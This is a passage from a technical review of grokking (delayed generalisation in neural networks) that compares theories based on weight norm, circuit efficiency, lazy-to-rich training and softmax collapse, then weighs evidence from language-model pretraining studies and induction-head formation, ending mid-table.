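Liu and colleagues argue that arithmetic produces grokking with standard starting weights, while images do not, because the critical norm depends on how the network represents its inputs. With random vectors for the numbers, a network has to learn on the order of p² separate sums for a modulus p, which takes large weights. With well-organised vectors, it has to distinguish only about p cases, and smaller weights are enough. A starting norm that suits the random vectors is therefore too large for the well-organised ones. For handwritten digits, the raw pixels are already a good representation, and improving it might raise accuracy from 95% to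 100%, whereas in modular arithmetic a good representation raises accuracy from chance to 100%.

This account predicts a delay outside toy tasks when the starting weights are too large, data are scarce, or the model must learn a representation from scratch to succeed.

### Grokking while the norm rises

The formula gives an infinite delay when the weight decay coefficient is zero. Yet Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their best-known run, on division, and Liu and colleagues used none in their own experiment on molecules. Liu and colleagues suggest that training can shrink the weight norm in other, implicit ways.

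That defence fails for an example in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023). They trained a two-layer network on 90% of the table for addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm increased. So grokking doesn't require a falling norm, though a falling norm may still set the timing in runs that use weight decay. Truong and colleagues claim that the memorised solution must have the larger norm. The example doesn't contradict their theorem, which covers only training with weight decay or a similar penalty.

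Even where the norm does fall, its role needs explaining. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that in many common networks, multiplying all the weights by the same number only rescales the outputs. Doubling the weights of such a network with three layers multiplies every output by eight and leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. The same classifications are therefore possible at every norm. Since the norm can't affect generalisation by limiting what such a network can compute, it must act through the course of training. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalisation "remains unclear".

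### Circuits that differ in cost

A second explanation compares the weight norms that the memorising and generalising solutions need. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits (output scores) from small weights. Once a network gets its training examples right, it can still lower the loss by making its answers more confident, which takes larger logits and normally larger weights. Weight decay pushes the weights to be smaller, and when these two effects balance, the more efficient circuit is stronger.

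Grokking then needs both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough with a simulation, in which two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits and gradient descent adjusted only their strengths. Held-out loss fell late when all these conditions were met. It never fell when the generalising table was less efficient, and it fell immediately when both tables were equally quick to learn.

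The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorising circuit has to store each additional example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. A generalising circuit already gets the new examples right, so its weights don't need to grow. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by comparing networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, with networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit for modular addition. The two circuits must be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, below which memorising is more efficient.

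This threshold leads to two new predictions. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if training continues on too small a subset of its data. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table for addition modulo 113, then on subsets of various sizes. Held-out accuracy stayed high for larger subsets and dropped almost to zero below a narrow range of sizes. Changing the strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on this range. The theory predicts this, because weight decay changes how fast a network moves between the circuits but not which circuit can produce the same outputs with smaller weights. Similar results on other tasks make it unlikely that ungrokking is specific to modular addition.

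The theory also predicts "semi-grokking", in which a network trained near the critical dataset size generalises late and only partly. This prediction was weaker, because the theory also allows one circuit to dominate completely. Varma and colleagues ran ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes, from 1,500 to 2,050 of the table's 12,769 sums. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and one of these reached 83% held-out accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully, and the researchers suspect that some of the six would also have generalised fully with more training.

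Varma and colleagues derived ungrokking from their explanation before looking for it, which makes it impressive evidence. It also shows that a generalising solution isn't necessarily permanent. But their explanation relies on weight decay as much as Liu and colleagues' does, and they call this its biggest limitation. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect, which would explain why grokking can still happen without weight decay but takes longer.

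They expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in realistic training too, but not to produce the same sudden change. Their account of a sharp transition requires two clusters of circuits with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and these probably cover a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies.

### From fixed to changing features

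Kumar and colleagues offer an explanation that requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm. A network can sometimes fit its training data with only tiny changes to its weights. During such "lazy" training, its output is approximately

output ≈ starting output + (starting gradient) · (change in weights)

For a given input, the gradient at the start of training measures how much a small change in each weight would change the output. While training is "lazy", these values act as a fixed set of features, and the network only adjusts the coefficient on each one, as in linear regression. In "rich" training, the features also change. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits its training data with nearly fixed features that don't suit the task, and only later learns better ones.

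In the case studied, a network has to learn the square of one particular combination of its D inputs. It needs on the order of D² examples if its features are fixed, but only on the order of D if it can change them. For 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100, leaving aside constant factors. With a number of examples between these two, a lazy network should fit its examples without generalising, then generalise if it eventually changes its features. In the experiment, the network at first fitted a linear function of the inputs, which made its held-out loss rise. The loss fell after one to two thousand passes through the examples, when the weights began to align with the relevant combination.

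In another experiment, the researchers kept the inputs the same and varied how well the labels matched the network's starting features. The network generalised immediately when the match was good and never generalised on the available data when it was very bad. It grokked when the match was between these extremes. This helps explain why researchers so often have to search for settings that produce grokking.

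Kumar and colleagues varied laziness directly by multiplying the network's output by a number α. When α is large, a small change in the weights has a large effect on the output, so the network can fit its data before its features change much. Increasing α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. They found this in both the enlarged-weight MNIST experiment and the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, without changing the size of the starting weights. This is strong evidence against a special role for the norm. Large starting weights also make training lazy, which would explain why enlarging them produces grokking.

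Lyu and colleagues connect this explanation with the waiting-time formula. They prove that a broad class of networks makes a sharp transition if it starts with large weights and trains with slight weight decay. Here α is the scale of the starting weights, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The transition comes at about

time ≈ ln(α) / λ

Until the scale of the weights has fallen from α to about 1, decay shrinks them but hardly changes their direction, and the network behaves like a model with fixed features. After that, small changes of direction are no longer enough to fit the data, and the features have to change. In this setting, the shrinking norm determines when training changes from lazy to rich. The late solution gives the largest margin between right and wrong answers for its weight norm, which is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency.

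The theorem describes the limit of very large starting weights and assumes the network's output starts at zero. Real training runs meet these conditions only approximately. Without weight decay, Lyu and colleagues' network for modular addition still generalised perfectly in the end, but gradually.

One example is a multiplication table with 95% of its entries missing. Early in training, the fixed-feature solution reproduces the known entries and fills every gap with zero. The model needed about ten steps to fit the known entries and about a million to fill the gaps correctly.

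They also constructed the opposite case, which they call "misgrokking". With 32 training points from a specially designed distribution, held-out accuracy reached 100% early, then dropped to nearly 50% after longer training, which is no better than chance for two classes. Late solutions are therefore better only when the kind of solution that training favours late suits the data and the kind it favours early does not.

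Outside toy tasks, the explanation predicts a delay wherever training begins lazily, the initial features suit the task poorly, and there is enough data for the model to generalise but not so much that training and held-out loss fall together. Kumar and colleagues give no formula for how much data or time this takes, and say that the effects of optimisers such as AdamW remain poorly understood.

### When the softmax runs out of digits

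Many networks fail to grok without weight decay, which is odd if grokking doesn't require it. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trace many of these failures to the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

Softmax takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. If the right answer's logit is 17 above the only other answer's, the other answer's exponential is e⁻¹⁷, or about 0.00000004, times the right answer's. The usual 32-bit numbers keep only about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds 1 + 0.00000004 to exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and so is the gradient for the right answer's logit. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Once it affects a large share of the training examples, learning stops.

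Logits get this large because, once a network has fitted its examples, scaling them all up lowers the loss without changing any answer. In most of the networks Prieto and colleagues studied, the training steps after this point lined up closely with the existing weights, especially in the last layer, so each step mostly made the weights larger. They argue that this scaling delays generalisation, and that the resulting collapse can prevent it altogether.

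They tested the two parts of the argument separately. To prevent the collapse, they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. Networks without weight decay then grokked on tasks where they had been stuck at chance, including addition modulo 113 with 40% of the table, and their weight norms rose substantially as they did. One of the tasks was sparse parity, where the network must find the few relevant bits in its input and decide whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Truong and colleagues had found no delay on that task in 15 runs with weight decay, and attributed this to a norm that was larger at the end than at memorisation. A rising norm evidently doesn't rule out a delay under other training conditions.

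To prevent the scaling itself, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each gradient that points along the weights:

adjusted gradient = g − ((w · g) / (w · w)) × w

where w is the list of weights and g the gradient. For weights of 3 and 4 and a gradient of 1 and 0, the adjusted gradient is 0.64 and −0.48, which is at right angles to the weights. With this method, which they call ⊥Grad ("ortho-grad"), a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 without an initial phase of overfitting and reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps.

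These results come from interventions, so they are stronger evidence of a cause than correlations would be, and they help explain other findings. Weight decay prevents collapse because it pulls against the direction in which the weights grow. Kumar and colleagues' network could grok without weight decay because they used squared error, a loss that increases again if the outputs overshoot their targets. However, Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in such settings, and their account does not explain why. Liu and colleagues' method of fixing the norm also stops the weights from growing, so its success in removing the delay fits this explanation as well as their own.

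When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits instead of its own separate input, the sums were harder to memorise and the network generalised without a delay. Whether modular addition produces grokking therefore depends partly on how the numbers are encoded. Their explanation predicts trouble outside toy tasks when a network can easily fit its whole training set and then keeps training on a loss close to zero.

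### Models with no features to discover

Several of these explanations refer to circuits or features, but some models that grok have neither in the usual sense. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced a delay in linear regression. The model's four inputs were a number x, its square, its cube, and sin(100x). Only x was needed, and the training set had just two points. They gave x a starting weight of 0.0005 and each of the other inputs 0.9. Training accuracy rose early, while held-out accuracy lagged until about 2,000 passes through the data. The model did not grok without weight decay.

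Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this required a very artificial starting point. Their second example, which used Gaussian processes, needed only typical starting values. A Gaussian process predicts the outcome for a new input from the outcomes of similar known inputs, and training adjusts how quickly similarity falls off with distance. These models grokked on a simple classification task and on parity with 3 relevant inputs hidden among 40. Again, the delay disappeared when the researchers removed the term that penalises complexity.

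Linear regression is better evidence than the Gaussian process that the delay can occur without feature learning. A Gaussian process changes which inputs count as similar, which resembles learning a feature, but the regression's four inputs stay the same throughout. Its delay came from three misleading weights that took time to shrink. The change from lazy to rich training therefore can't explain every delay, and a late rise in held-out accuracy doesn't show that a model has found a new representation, let alone that it understands its task.

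Miller and colleagues propose that grokking can occur in any model whose training balances error against complexity, if the model can reach low error before low complexity. This makes the effect more general but less informative about neural networks in particular. They also lengthened the delay in small neural networks by adding 10 to 40 random bits to the inputs of arithmetic tasks, and the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits. Irrelevant inputs make it easier to fit the training examples in a way that doesn't generalize.

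Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, show that a complexity penalty isn't always necessary either. They analyse a linear classifier that separates two groups of points, trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The best boundary passes through the origin, but the model has an adjustable offset, the bias, which can shift the boundary away from it. Late in training, the points nearest the boundary determine almost all of each step. If one group has more of these points, the bias moves away from zero.

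The bias stays bounded while the weights keep growing, so the shift eventually becomes negligible. But the weights grow only as the logarithm of the number of steps. To double their size at a thousand steps, and so halve the shift, training has to continue to about a million steps. This produces a long delay even though there are no features to learn, there is no weight decay and the norm is rising. The analysis applies to data that a straight boundary can separate, although Vedantam and colleagues also observed the predicted behaviour of the bias in a deep network trained on MNIST. Their paper, too, is a preprint without a named journal or conference.

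### Which conditions ordinary training shares

The experiments suggest that several mechanisms can delay generalisation. In most cases, training quickly finds a solution that fits the examples, then moves slowly towards a different kind of solution that generalises. The cause of this slowness can differ between models, so whether ordinary training shares it depends on which of the conditions for delay it meets.

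| Condition | In grokking experiments | In training a large language model on new text |
|---|---|---|
| The network fits its whole training set before generalising | yes | unlikely |
| The dataset is close to the smallest that allows generalisation | usually, by design | not by design, though examples of a rare skill may be few |
| The starting weights are unusually large | in the image, text and molecule experiments | not with standard settings |
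| Training uses weight decay | usually, and often strong | usually, but weaker |
| The network has to build useful features from scratch | yes in arithmetic, no in linear models | yes, at the start |
| Memorising and generalising solutions are far apart | yes in arithmetic | doubtful, since many circuits contribute |

The first condition matters most because several of the explanations depend on it. The waiting-time formula applies only once the gradient of the loss has almost vanished. A language model that sees new text at every step keeps getting substantial gradients, so its weights don't simply shrink. The formula therefore doesn't apply to such a model, although it would give a wait of about 11,000 steps for a decay coefficient of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.001 and a norm ratio of 3. Softmax collapse also requires the model to be nearly certain about a large share of the training examples,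 which is unrealistic for ordinary text because many next words are unpredictable.

Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset, is closer to the grokking experiments. It may involve several passes over the same examples, and the model may fit them almost completely. But the model starts with features from its earlier training. If those features suit the new task, they should shorten or remove the delay, on Liu and colleagues' and Kumar and colleagues' accounts. A delay might be more likely with a small specialised dataset for which existing features are little use, such as a table of results from an unfamiliar experiment.

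Ordinary training shares some of the processes that underlie grokking. Networks learn features, weight decay acts on their weights, and some solutions take longer to learn than others. Prieto and colleagues cite work suggesting that weight decay also helps to avoid rounding problems in large language models. None of this implies that such models go through a long period of perfect training accuracy and poor generalisation, and the evidence for a shared delay is much weaker than the evidence for shared processes.

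### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Many existing experiments change several things at once. Enlarging the starting weights, for example, raises the norm, makes training lazier and can bring on softmax collapse sooner. Kumar and colleagues showed how to separate the norm from laziness in a two-layer network by lowering the output scale to compensate for larger weights. The learning curves depended mainly on the combination of weight size and output scale, as expected if laziness matters more than the norm. Repeating this in deeper networks with AdamW and weight decay would show whether the norm has any separate effect on the delay.

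Researchers could also track how the features change while using ⊥Grad. If the features start to change earlier and the network generalises at the same point, then growing logits probably delay generalisation by holding back feature learning, and the two explanations describe parts of one process. If the timing of feature learning stays the same while the delay disappears, the explanations compete.

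The most useful test for ordinary training would apply the methods that remove grokking to models not set up to grok. Researchers would train these models with standard starting weights and full datasets, with and without ⊥Grad or a smaller output scale, and compare held-out performance at the same training loss. If the methods made the models generalise markedly earlier, ordinary training would probably share the cause, even if the effect were too gradual to look like grokking. If they made no difference across several architectures and many seeds, the limited view would have much stronger support. Researchers could test a delay law in a similar way by publishing its predictions for a new task before anyone runs it.

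## Whether language models grok

Power and colleagues could recognise grokking easily because their network fitted its training equations almost perfectly and the held-out equations came from the same table. Pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, offers no such comparison between training and held-out examples. The model sees most of its text about once. It also learns from text of every kind, and nobody divides the examples of a particular skill, such as verb agreement, into a training set and a held-out set.

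Researchers who look for grokking in language models therefore have to decide what counts as fitting and as generalising. Jeffares and van der Schaar list three features that make a learning curve more like grokking: a long gap between training and test performance, training accuracy that is nearly perfect rather than just no longer rising, and an abrupt rise in test performance. The training and test examples should also come from the same task, as they did in the original experiments. By this standard, small transformers of the kind used for language do grok when they train for a long time on a closed set of artificial facts. Studies of pretraining have found skills that develop late or unevenly, which is a weaker result.

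### Artificial facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments closest to the original. They generated 2,000 entities with 20 random facts about each, which gave 40,000 basic facts. Some pairs of facts can be combined. If Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on all the basic facts and some of the combinations, then tested it on other combinations. The model had to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

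In the main run, the model reached over 99% accuracy on its training set after about 14,000 steps. Its accuracy on unseen combinations was at most 9.2% up to that point and approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. This is grokking by the original definition, with facts in place of sums. The training data was still far from ordinary language, because the facts were random and each entity and relation was a single token.

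Wang and colleagues also had the model learn 5% of the basic facts only individually, never in combination. The model did not learn to combine these facts, even after 2 million training steps. It also grokked a second task, comparing two entities by an attribute such as age, and there it could use facts that it had only seen individually.

To explain the difference, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal states with states from a different input and checked whether the answer changed. When the model combined facts, its lower layers looked up the first one (Barack's wife) and its upper layers looked up the second (Michelle's year of birth). The upper layers therefore needed their own copy of the second fact, and nothing in training pushed the model to store a copy there if the fact never appeared as the second step. Comparing facts doesn't require this order, because the lower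 layers can look up both facts in the same place and the upper layers only compare the results. So the rule that the model learned through grokking for combining facts did not apply to every fact it knew.

The delay depended on the ratio of combinations to basic facts in the training data. With 18 combinations per basic fact, the model reached 96.7% on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting its training set, so generalization was not delayed. Increasing the number of entities at a fixed ratio made little difference. Wang and colleagues present this as a correction to theories based on a critical dataset size, including that of Varma and colleagues. They propose that the distribution of the data matters instead.

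Their explanation is nevertheless close to Varma and colleagues' idea of efficient circuits. It is based on how many facts each solution has to store. The main run had 38,000 basic facts that could appear in combinations and 7.2 combinations for each, or about 274,000 combinations. A memorising solution stores both the basic facts and the combinations, about 312,000 facts in total. A generalising solution stores at most two copies of the basic facts, or 76,000. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, so their ratio stays the same. Adding combinations increases the number of facts a memorising solution has to store but barely affects the generalising solution.

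### The same curve from a different mechanism

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, used the same task to study what a model gains from grokking. Their transformer used the same weights in successive layers, so facts stored for the first reasoning step were also available for the second. It did learn to combine the facts that had been kept apart. The model fitted its training set after about 100,000 training steps. Over the next 200,000, its middle layers began to represent the intermediate entity (Michelle) consistently. Its answers stabilised only after a million steps.

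He and colleagues then added training examples in which the separated facts appeared as the second step, but not as the first. Accuracy again rose long after the model had fitted its training data, but this model did not reach its answers through the intermediate entity. This difference mattered when the researchers taught both models 2,000 new facts. The first model could often use a new fact at once if it came first in the combination, but not if it came second. The other model memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

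These results apply only to transformers that share weights between layers, and He and colleagues tried only a few ways of adding examples. But the results show that a late rise in accuracy is not enough to identify what a model has learned. This is a problem for studies of pretraining, most of which identify grokking by the shape of a curve.

### Copying random strings

In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024), Lv, Xie and colleagues trained models with 162 million weights on 40 billion tokens of ordinary text. They tested the models with prompts containing 50 strings of random tokens, each about 18 tokens long, followed by the first 12 tokens of one string. The model had to supply the rest of that string. The training loss levelled off after 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and rose sharply at 15 billion.

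Here, "fitted" means that the loss on ordinary text has levelled off, and "generalised" means that the model can copy random strings. These are different tasks, so the result is far from grokking as originally defined. Loss on ordinary text also levels off well above zero, so a plateau doesn't mean that the model has fitted its text. The surge could just mean that the models learned a difficult skill late.

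Lv and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and offer a second measurement, the in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues, which stabilised after about 4,000 steps, or 1.85 billion tokens. They infer that the models had by then learned to copy within their training text, long before they could copy random strings. That would be closer to grokking, but the score is an indirect measure of copying, and repeating a name in ordinary text is probably much easier than finding one random string among 50. The models may have learned to copy well enough to help with ordinary text and then continued to improve.

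Some of their other results do resemble grokking. Models trained with three different batch sizes all learned to copy after roughly 38,000 steps, although the largest batches contained four times as many tokens as the smallest. Dropout, a form of regularisation that here randomly disabled 10% of the attention weights during training, brought the surge forward from 15 billion tokens to 10 billion. But regularisation can help with many kinds of learning, so neither result shows that the models first memorised examples of copying.

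### A model with seven billion weights

The largest model in these pretraining studies is OLMoE, an openly published mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion weights. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten of the model's checkpoints. They took 10,000 passages of OLMoE's training data from each of four areas (mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry) and compared the model's losses on these passages with its answers to benchmark questions.

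Li and colleagues counted a passage as memorised once its loss fell below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 nats of its final value. They counted a question as generalised once the model answered it correctly and made at most one error on it afterwards. They then grouped passages by when the model memorised them and questions by when it learned to answer them, and matched the passage and question groups whose texts were most similar. In the matched groups, accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the passages had levelled off, which they call "local grokking". They report that global grokking, in which a model memorises most of its data together and later improves on most test questions at once, "cannot be found" in pretraining.

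Li and colleagues define memorisation much more loosely than Power and colleagues did. They chose loss thresholds so that 20–25% of the passages would qualify, and in a check on the chemistry passages they tried thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0 nats. At a loss of 2.0 nats, the model gives the right token a typical probability of only about 14%, whereas Power and colleagues' network got almost every training equation right. Because OLMoE saw most of its data about once, a passage could count as memorised before the model had trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalisation.

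The way they formed the groups also affects the curves. If a group contains only questions that the model began to answer reliably at a certain checkpoint, the group's average accuracy has to rise around that checkpoint, however gradually the model improves on the whole benchmark. They also concentrated on passages that the model had memorised early, to leave more checkpoints for what followed, which makes the matched jump more likely to come later. A better test would choose the pairs without regard to when the model learned them.

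Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two further objections. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so it is unclear whether pretraining alone produced the changes. They also identified memorisation by training loss alone, with no held-out examples for comparison. Li and colleagues fine-tuned because the raw checkpoints followed instructions poorly, and they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their main correlations hardly changed when they doubled the rank of these matrices in one area. The result does not seem to depend on the rank, but fine-tuning may still have contributed to the jumps.

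Li and colleagues' stronger finding concerns the routes that passages take through the experts. Routes within each area became more alike after the loss on the passages had levelled off, although routes for mathematics did not become more like those for code. The model was still reorganising its computation while the loss looked flat, much as Nanda and colleagues' network did during circuit formation. Two measures of the routes also correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, with absolute values of 0.92 or more. But these correlations are based on at most ten checkpoints, and quantities that change steadily during training tend to correlate whether or not one causes the other.

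### Grammar with and without exposure

Muckatira and colleagues wanted a training set and a held-out set for the same skill. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on about 200 million tokens of web text and tested them on BLiMP, a collection of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

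They extracted from each pair the phrases containing the difference and the words needed to judge it, here "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either phrase occurred word for word in the training text, they counted the pair as exposed. Exposed pairs stood in for the training set, and unexposed pairs for the held-out set. The lag is the number of steps between a model reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching it on unexposed pairs. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 2,000 steps.

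To check whether such a lag could arise by chance, they divided each set of pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the sizes of the two groups the same, and computed

p = (random splits with a lag at least as long + 1) / 1,001

If no random split has a lag as long as the observed one, p is about 0.001. They counted a lag as significant if p was below 0.05. The 60-million-weight model, which they trained with three random seeds, gave these results:

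| Grammatical phenomenon | Lag in steps, by seed | Seeds with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement 1 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner–noun agreement 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 1 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 2 | 300, 900, threshold not reached | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| "There" with raising verbs | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

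Five of the six eligible phenomena therefore showed a lag in at least two seeds. In the smaller and larger models, the exposed pairs also generally reached high accuracy first.

Of the pretraining studies, this one is closest to the original definition in one respect, since both groups of examples test the same skill, but it is far from that definition in others. The threshold for the exposed pairs was 80%, well short of a near-perfect fit, and the lags covered only one to nine checkpoints. Accuracy also rose gradually in some cases. In one seed, accuracy on unexposed pairs for the first determiner–noun set passed 70% at step 500, 80% at step 1,000 and 90% at step 1,400. When accuracy rises this slowly, a small, steady difference between two groups is enough to produce a lag of several hundred steps. Muckatira and colleagues call their finding an analogue of grokking and contrast it with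 the prolonged gaps of the classical experiments.

The choice of phenomena further limits the result. BLiMP has 67 sets of pairs. The researchers excluded 19 that the model learned too early and 27 on which it never reached 80%. They excluded six more because the grammatical difference depended on the whole sentence. They then dropped sets with fewer than 100 exposed pairs and sets whose unexposed pairs never reached 80%. The paper's counts for these last stages are inconsistent, with four sets dropped for too few exposed pairs in its text and six in its table. These rules make it possible to measure a lag, and none of them requires the exposed pairs to improve first. But only six of the 67 sets remain, so the study can't show how common the lag is. Its later analyses of the models' internals also exclude the one eligible set without a lag.

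It is also unclear whether exposure caused the lag. Phrases that occur in a sample of web text probably contain more common words than phrases that don't, and a model may learn the grammar of common words first. Random splits can't rule this out, because they spread common and rare words evenly over both groups. In addition, a pair counted as exposed if its phrase appeared at any time during the 2,000 steps, even if the model had already learned the pair.

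### Jumps in reinforcement learning

Researchers have also reported grokking in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on puzzles in a programming language invented for the study. Before training, the model solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

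If every attempt scores zero, training has nothing to reinforce. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still produced almost no complete solutions. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded for about 450 steps, and then the success rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. They report the same pattern with other models and other kinds of problem.

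The jump is abrupt, but this definition of grokking has little in common with the original. The flat curve here is the reward on the training puzzles, which the model had not yet learned to solve, so there was no early fit from which it could later generalise. The model fitted its training puzzles late, and the long wait has a different explanation from the delay in the original experiments.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers an account of training on tasks of mixed length. It proves that, under the conditions of its theorem, each increase in length brings a long period with almost no reward, followed by a rapid rise. Until the model can reliably carry out all the steps of a long task, most of its successes are lucky guesses, which contain no useful information about the method. Meanwhile, training on shorter tasks continues to improve features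 that the longer ones need. The paper also uses the word "grokking", although its account does not involve memorisation.

### Finished models from the largest developers

None of these studies tests whether a frontier model groks. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5 on their puzzles, but only after it had been trained. Wang and colleagues gave a harder version of their comparison task to GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both leading models in 2024. The large models' best result was 37.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 99.3% for the small grokked transformer. However, the small transformer had trained on the facts at length, while the large models had to find them in the prompt. The comparison therefore shows an advantage of storing facts in the weights, but not whether the large models had grokked anything during their own training.

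A proper test of whether a language model groks requires checkpoints from throughout training. Researchers also need the training text if they want to know which examples the model has seen. Li and colleagues could study OLMoE because its developers had published both. Developers of frontier models generally publish neither, so outside researchers can't run such a test on those models.

### Whether training longer helps

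Grokking seems to suggest that a model that has only memorised its data should be trained for longer, and van Duijn and colleagues draw the same lesson. Wang and colleagues' experiments allow a direct check, because they trained their model on the same data repeatedly. The training set contained about 314,000 facts, and each step used 512 of them, so one pass took about 610 steps. The model needed about 23 passes to fit the data and over 1,100 to master unseen combinations. After more than 3,000 passes, it still could not combine facts that it had seen only individually.

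These numbers make the advice impractical for pretraining. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and a thousand passes through that text would need about a thousand times the compute. A small fine-tuning dataset is more promising, since a developer could feasibly repeat it that often. Even then, longer training may not work, and failure is hard to predict from the accuracy curve. At 2 million steps, the curve did not show whether the model needed more time or would never succeed. Longer training can also make a model worse, as Lyu and colleagues showed with a constructed case of "misgrokking."

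More varied training examples worked better than longer training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a higher ratio of combinations to basic facts shortened the delay and eventually removed it. In a study by He and colleagues, the training data also included examples in which the separated facts appeared both as the first step and as the second. The model learned to combine these facts within 300,000 steps instead of about a million, through the same internal mechanism, and was just as good at using new facts afterwards. The researchers conclude that long training may be necessary when suitable examples are scarce, but that with enough of them, developers can stop once the model has fitted its training set.

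The word "over-training" adds to the confusion. Van Duijn and colleagues use it both for the extra steps that lead to grokking and for the training of models such as Llama 3 8B on far more tokens per weight than the rule of thumb requires. Those extra tokens come from a much larger body of text. Developers accept the cost because a small model trained on so much text performs well and is cheap to run. The success of these models is therefore not evidence that repeating a small dataset will turn memorisation into understanding.

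### What would settle the question

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by deciding at random which examples a model sees. They would invent a skill that ordinary text does not contain, such as plural endings for made-up nouns, and write several thousand examples of it. They would add a random half to the pretraining text, repeating each example a fixed number of times, and keep the other half out. Common words would then be equally frequent in both halves. The researchers would save checkpoints often, test them without fine-tuning, and repeat the experiment with several seeds, model sizes and numbers of repetitions.

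They would also have to set the criteria before training. For grokking in the original sense, the model should get nearly all the inserted examples right while staying close to chance on the held-out ones, and this gap should last several times as long as the fitting took. If this happened with as few repetitions as ordinary text contains, it would be strong evidence that language models grok in normal pretraining. If it took hundreds of repetitions, grokking would matter mainly for fine-tuning and for text that recurs unusually often. If accuracy rose on the inserted and held-out examples together, however often the inserted ones appeared, the models would not be grokking this skill. Because of He and colleagues' result, any late rise would have to be followed by a test on newly introduced nouns to check whether the model had learned the rule.

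Testing the advice to train longer would require a separate experiment, in which one group of models makes more passes through a small dataset and another uses the same compute on more varied examples. Open models such as OLMoE make both experiments possible at the scale of 7 billion weights. For frontier models, the developers would have to run the experiments themselves or give outside researchers access to the training process.

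## When induction heads form, and what they depend on

Olsson and colleagues saw the phase change in every model with more than one layer, always within the first few billion tokens of training. Later experiments suggest that this consistency came from the text and settings their models shared, rather than from a fixed stage at which any transformer forms induction heads once it has trained on enough text. By changing the data or the settings, researchers have moved the point at which the heads form by a factor of twenty or more, and in some cases have stopped them from forming.

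### A formula for the formation point

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models of 50 to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B (sequences per training step) and the context size C (tokens per sequence), so each step used B × C tokens. At 30 checkpoints per model, they recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head. This score typically stays flat, climbs and then levels off, so they fitted three straight lines to the curve and took the first bend as the formation point.

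They then fitted a formula to 35 models, including six from the Pythia family:

tokens at formation ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. Two very different settings show how much the result varies:

| Batch size | Context size | Tokens per step | Steps until formation | Tokens until formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 2,048 | about 10,200 | about 21 million |
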